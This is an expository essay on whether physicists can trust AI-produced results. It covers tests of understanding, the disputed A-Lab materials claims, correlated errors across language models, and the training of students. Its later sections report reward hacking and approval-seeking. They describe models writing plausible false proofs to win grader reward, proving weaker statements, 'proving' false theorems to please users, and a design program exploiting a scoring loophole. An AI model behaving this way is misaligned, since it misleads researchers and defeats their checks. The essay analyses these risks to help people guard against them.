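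Some reasons for trusting 98 co-authors don't apply to an AI, even one with a better record. In Hardwig's example, each number came from someone who could explain it if asked. Humphreys makes a similar distinction between divided work, which no one person fully understands, and a large computation, whose steps no person or group could follow in full. Colleagues also have reasons to be honest, since inventing data can end a career. A good colleague will say when a question is outside their field, whereas a network trained on small pendulum swings will usually return a period for a 60° swing without warning. A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer, as Anthropic's experiment with 36 + 59 showed.

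In one way, though, a machine is easier to trust than a colleague, because researchers can give the same model 10,000 problems with known answers, change one detail in each and run it again. Nobody can test a colleague like that, and specialists make mistakes too. The *TheoPhysEval* problems contained some that GPT-6 Astra corrected. Trusting a network is more like trusting a measuring instrument, which physicists calibrate on things they already know. The difference is that somebody designed the instrument and can usually say when it will fail.

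### A test of understanding

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), by Mario Krenn and 11 co-authors, proposes a way to judge whether an AI understands its results. It builds on the work of the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who understands the pendulum knows that a large swing takes longer than a small one without calculating that the difference at 60° is 7.3%. Krenn's group adds that an AI with scientific understanding should be able to pass it on to a human expert.

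Their test has a human student, a human referee, and a teacher who may be a person or an AI. The teacher explains a theory to the student. The referee then questions them separately about what the theory implies in various situations. The teacher passes if the referee can't detect a difference in quality between the student's explanations and the teacher's.

The paper describes three roles that AI can play in scientific understanding:

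1. It can be a "computational microscope" that shows people things they can't observe directly, for instance by simulating the motion of molecules.
2. It can be a source of inspiration that produces surprising results for people to explain, as Krenn's programs for designing experiments do.
3. It can be an "agent of understanding" that develops an insight itself and teaches it to people. In 2022 the group knew of no AI that had done this.

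In the first two roles, people do the understanding, so both fit Duede's argument well. The test is meant for the third role and doesn't involve examining the AI's internal workings, so an AI might pass by repeating a good textbook, unless the referee asks about situations that no textbook covers. AlphaZero's chess lessons would probably not pass in their present form, because AlphaZero gave the grandmasters no explanation that a referee could compare with their own.

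A harder objection is that the test makes understanding depend on the student. An AI that developed a correct theory too difficult for any person to learn would fail the test. That result is fair if the purpose of physics is human understanding, as Krenn thinks it is. The test can't settle whether people should accept such a theory anyway.

### Does insisting on explanation slow physics down?

Gambhir and colleagues write that models which people can't even partly understand, explain or validate are "of little-to-no scientific value". A model needs to meet only one of these conditions, and only partly, so a black box can still have scientific value by this standard. A physicist who has tested one in simple limits and compared it with known theory has already validated it to some extent. Gambhir and colleagues also conjecture that if a model has any predictive value, something about it must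 be explainable.

Their case for explanation is more convincing. If a black box makes good predictions on one set of data, its users can't tell whether this was a fluke or would survive a slight change in the data. A reliabilist would reply that they can change the data and see, which is true for the changes that someone thinks of making. Gambhir and colleagues also imagine a physicist before 1920 whose symbolic regression program returns this formula for the energy of a planet of mass m orbiting a star of mass M:

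V = −GMm/r + α/r³

The first term is Newton's. The second might mean that the program isn't strict enough about keeping formulas short, that the model is unreliable, or that Newton's theory is incomplete. The physicist can't tell which from the fit alone. General relativity does add a term of this form, whose strength depends on the planet's angular momentum, so an α fitted to Mercury should be wrong for Venus. A physicist with only the fit would have no reason to expect this.

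Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, raise the opposite possibility, that AI systems might develop new kinds of mathematics they can communicate to each other but not to people. In that case, trying to understand it all "might just slow down progress". They mention two early signs of this, AI agents that drifted away from ordinary language when they worked together and language models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

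The argument about speed is strong if people have to explain every result before anyone may use it. Physicists took much longer to check the gluon proof and write it up than the model took to produce it. But people can often check a result first and explain it later. Shalyt and colleagues describe how Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be run backwards. The counterexample was opaque at first, but people could accept it before they worked out the geometry behind it and generalised it. A mathematician can check such a counterexample just by confirming that the formula is of the right kind and that two different inputs give the same output. A prediction about the physical world seldom allows such a complete check, so there is more reason to want an explanation early.

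Shalyt and colleagues argue for explanation. In their account, physics moved from predicting patterns, with laws such as Kepler's, to building theories on principles, but the most prominent AI work has recently moved from explicit formulas back to prediction. They know of no AI that has introduced a new physical principle or mathematical framework. They also worry that a black box can't reach the kind of crisis that leads to a new theory, because its makers can always retrain it. For example, astronomers noticed the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit because it contradicted their theory. A network trained on Mercury's positions would have adjusted its parameters to fit the drift, leaving no discrepancy to explain.

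However, Shalyt and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may sometimes be the best anyone can get. Simple laws are often possible because effects on different scales can be separated. For example, an astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit without knowing anything about its atoms. In many materials, and in much of chemistry and biology, these effects can't be separated, and there may be no short theory to find. Nobody knows whether protein folding is like this or whether people have missed the underlying law. In such cases it is reasonable to use the predictions and keep looking for a theory, since a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

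Ted Chiang imagined where this could lead in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a short story published in Nature in 2000. The story is an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Enhanced humans, called metahumans, now make all the discoveries and share them in a form that ordinary people can't take in. Human scientists interpret the results, some by translating the metahumans' publications and others by taking apart their devices to learn what physical principles they use. The editorial defends this work as worthwhile. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari did similar work on their AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors, although they already knew the equations the program had used.

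## What are the risks of building on results that nobody can derive?

The main risk is that a mistake spreads into other work before anyone finds it. Suppose a calculation relies on ten earlier results, each with a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If the calculation then disagrees with an experiment, physicists who have the ten derivations can look through them for the faulty step. Without the derivations, they can still test each result again, but they may not know which conditions to test. Shalyt and colleagues think that models that predict without explaining are harder to supervise, falsify and verify.

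### New materials that were already known

In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that its automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted over 17 days. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) describes how algorithms chose the recipes and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other algorithms then identified the products from their x-ray diffraction patterns, the peaks that appear when x-rays scatter off the atoms of a crystal.

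Leeman, Liu and colleagues reexamined the published x-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024). They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products they counted as full successes. For 18 of them, the proposed structure fitted the x-ray pattern too badly for the fit to mean anything. The most common error, which affected 24 products, was mistaking a known crystal for a new one with its atoms in a different order.

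The A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated materials in which every element has its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra x-ray peak near 21.1°. The measured pattern lacks this peak and looks like that of a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 Å wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å wide in pure nickel oxide (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). In a three-to-one mixture it should be about 4.203 Å wide, which matches the width in the A-Lab's own file.

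For some targets, x-rays could hardly have shown whether the compound was ordered, with each element in its own positions, or disordered, with elements mixed. The A-Lab reported an ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter x-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions produce nearly the same pattern. Chemists had already described the disordered version in the 1980s.

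Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered the first criticisms in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. The team's later *Author Correction* states that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and this work, which reviewers examined, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. They removed one other compound because it had been in the training data. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel", but the summary line on an online copy of the corrected paper still credits the A-Lab with discovering 41 novel compounds.

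The two sides still disagree about how good the fits are, but much of the dispute is about what to count as a success. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the product is a partly disordered version of it, while Leeman and colleagues call such a product a known material. The laboratory probably made most of its targets, but the original paper's claim of discovery was wrong.

These results were not strictly opaque, since chemists could redo the analysis from the published patterns. Robert Palgrave of University College London did so and reported problems soon after publication. An error in a result that nobody can redo could last much longer. Leeman and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain the data with known ones, and should measure its composition as well as its x-ray pattern. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput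 materials predictions*, reports a more recent case, in which MatterGen, a Microsoft model for inventing materials, "predicted" a compound that was in its training data.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The A-Lab took both its targets and their expected x-ray patterns from calculations that assumed ordered crystals, so its own checks were unlikely to reveal errors in that assumption. A language model can likewise miss another model's errors, because companies train their models on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same one of the three wrong answers 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their errors.

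This makes a vote among models less informative than it looks. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of n models, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The vote is then worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a ρ of 0.391 for nine models, which makes them worth 9/4.13, or 2.2. Even a thousand such models would be worth less than 1/0.391, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. However, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

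Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the newer models GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would. At that rate, two models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 4.9% of cases, instead of the 0.64% expected if they were independent, so the second model would miss about six in ten of the first one's mistakes.

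Some of those mistakes may be errors in the answer key, as most were in the physics tests that the Yale team audited. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker models, but those models were already wrong 37% of the time. For models that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for much of the overlap in their mistakes.

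None of these measurements used physics derivations. The nearest physics example is the black-hole problem in *TheoPhysEval*, on which models from different companies made the same mistake. People probably share fewer errors with each other than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

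A second model can still help find errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model.

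Planted errors may also be the wrong way to test a checker. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the kind that the model it checks tends to make. Suppose the available checkers can never detect 5% of a model's errors, and each check catches 90% of the others. One check lets through 14.5% of all errors and three let through 5.1%, but a hundred still let through 5%.

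To get below that 5%, physicists need a different kind of check, such as a simulation, a limiting case or a Lean proof. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the models share. They also found that strong and weak models share very few errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But a majority vote of six strong and five weak models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three newest strong models alone.

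### When people think they understand

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do because a model predicts it well. They may also believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. For example, a physicist who studies plasmas only with networks built from pairwise forces may stop thinking about forces among three particles. Messeri and Crockett add that scientists may treat an AI as free of any point of view, although it reflects the choices of the people who built it and the data they used.

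Their paper argues its case without an experiment, but a later experiment supports part of it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, 2026) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points better than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. But the study measured confidence in answers, which is only loosely related to understanding an explanation, and physicists may do better when checking work in their own field.

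In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then had them write out how the devices work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. A physicist can test their understanding of an AI's explanation in a similar way, by putting it away, writing down what should happen if one part of the system changes, and then running the simulation. Krenn and colleagues did something like this with their detectors when they sealed a light leak or made the mirrors infinitely heavy.

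### More papers and fewer people trained to check them

Submissions in high-energy theory, the field that includes quantum gravity and the theory of gluons, rose by about 30% in 2026. In *Some HEP-TH News*, Peter Woit attributes the rise to language models and says he hasn't heard of many significant new results from it. If referees' total hours stay the same, 30% more papers means about 23% less time to review each one.

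Submissions are growing in other fields too. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called this a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. That is not very surprising, since the limit still allows 24 papers a year, more than most physicists would ever write. It may stop the most extreme cases, but it doesn't make the remaining papers easier to check.

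Fewer people may also be able to check such results in the future. Theorists learn to judge calculations largely by doing many of them, and AI now does the ones that suit beginners. In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a research calculation at the level of a second-year graduate student. Students at that stage usually start on well-defined projects, which are also the ones that suit AI best. Suvrat Raju, whose team compiled the problems in *TheoPhysEval*, has paused taking doctoral students. Raju told Kagan-Kans that the tests had roughly reached the limit of the well-defined calculations that people can do.

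Some evidence from schools suggests that AI can hinder learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom had a chatbot for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody had a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The effect may differ in size for doctoral students, who are older and more motivated, but a supervisor could take a similar approach by having students attempt a calculation before they see the AI's.

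A calculation that Woit describes shows why this training matters. Claude worked out how six particles interact in a simplified relative of the theory of gluons, to an accuracy of nine "loops", or successive levels of correction. The calculation used known methods and cost one to two thousand dollars. The result went to Lance Dixon, a specialist with techniques for validating it. Woit wonders whether such tools will lead theorists to new insights or let anyone with the money and no expertise replace them. Someone with no expertise could have run Claude, but would have had much more trouble checking the answer.

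Other physicists expect easier calculation to help. Kagan-Kans suggests that it may let physicists calculate less, at least for a while, and return to an older, more conceptual way of working. The theorist Juan Maldacena says AI is useful for calculations that were perhaps too long to do before. In Harvard Gazette's *I don’t know if this is going to turn out well* (2026), the physicist Michael Brenner argues that universities need more graduate students, because each should now be able to achieve more. Brenner also spent five days on the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and was still not quite convinced that it was correct. Few people without years of training could usefully do this kind of checking.

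Both views can be right about different people. Maldacena did decades of calculation before AI and can use the time it saves to think about concepts, but a student who starts with AI lacks that experience. Physicists have yet to agree on what students still need to practise. The American Physical Society is preparing a policy statement on AI, and Sarah Demers, the Yale physicist leading the work, is asking which parts of doing physics should endure, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026).

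### Answers that aim at approval

When companies train language models by reinforcement learning, a grader scores the answers. Unless the grader can always tell right answers from wrong ones, a model can score as well with a convincing wrong answer as with a correct one.

Suppose an AI can prove half of the theorems it attempts. If it reports failure on the rest, it earns a reward 50% of the time. If it instead writes plausible false proofs for the rest, and the grader accepts 30% of those, it earns a reward 65% of the time. Training then favours false proofs, and 15 of every 65 accepted proofs, or 23%, are wrong. If Lean is the grader, it rejects every false proof and they earn nothing, although a model could still gain by proving a weaker statement than the one people wanted. The danger is therefore greatest where people judge a long argument by how convincing it looks.

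In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning makes models seek their grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they used versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek approval, but it comes from a single run of an older model, and safety training might reduce the effect.

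Models can also agree with users who are wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI in economic theory, cites a test called BrokenMath, in which researchers gave models false theorems and asked for proofs. The best model still "proved" about 29% of them. A physicist who asks an AI to confirm a favourite conjecture runs a similar risk of getting a "proof" of something false.

Neither test involved physics research, so the claim that approval-seeking threatens physics results is an inference. Physicists have seen a milder version of the problem in Urania, the detector-design program that exploited a loophole in its scoring. It was milder because Urania has no information about what people want, and Krenn's team could see the spikes of sensitivity that the loophole produced on a graph. A language model can write a long argument for its answer, and a flaw on page 70 may be harder to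 spot.

*Theorist Toolbox* recommends relying on a check that doesn't depend on the model's tendency to agree with the user, such as the kernel of a proof assistant. Physicists can also avoid revealing which answer they hope for. Another easy test is to ask one copy of the model to prove a statement and another copy to prove its opposite. If both return a proof, at least one proof is wrong, and the model's agreement is very weak evidence that a statement is true.

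### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking a result is much easier than producing it, people can use AI systems they don't trust. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, takes this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that checking results is much easier than producing them in virtually every field of practical research. Supporters can point to equations, whose solutions are often hard to find but easy to check by substitution.

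John Wentworth, another safety researcher, replies in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that such examples come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy their solutions are to check. As a counterexample, he points out that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

Some results in physics are easier to check than to produce, and others are harder. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and columns, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check the answer, a physicist can pick a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiply it by the original two tables in turn, and compare the result with the same list multiplied by the answer. This takes at most three million multiplications, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time.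 The chance that a wrong answer passes with 20 random lists is less than one in a million, no matter what the error is. By contrast, writing down a formula for quantum gravity that gives finite answers takes a few seconds, but showing that the theory is consistent may take years.

So Christiano's claim holds for many calculations but is much weaker for new theories and for networks that people want to use under untested conditions. A system that aims at approval would also gain most from presenting results in a form that is hard to check. Physicists can ask for a certificate, such as AI-Hilbert's multipliers, with each answer.

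*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) extends the idea to a person questioning a model. The person doesn't need to see how the model works if each false claim has only a limited chance of surviving the questioning, however the model defends it. The random lists meet this condition for multiplication. A second language model acting as the questioner usually doesn't meet it, because language models can favour an answer for its length or position, and the model being questioned could learn to exploit that.
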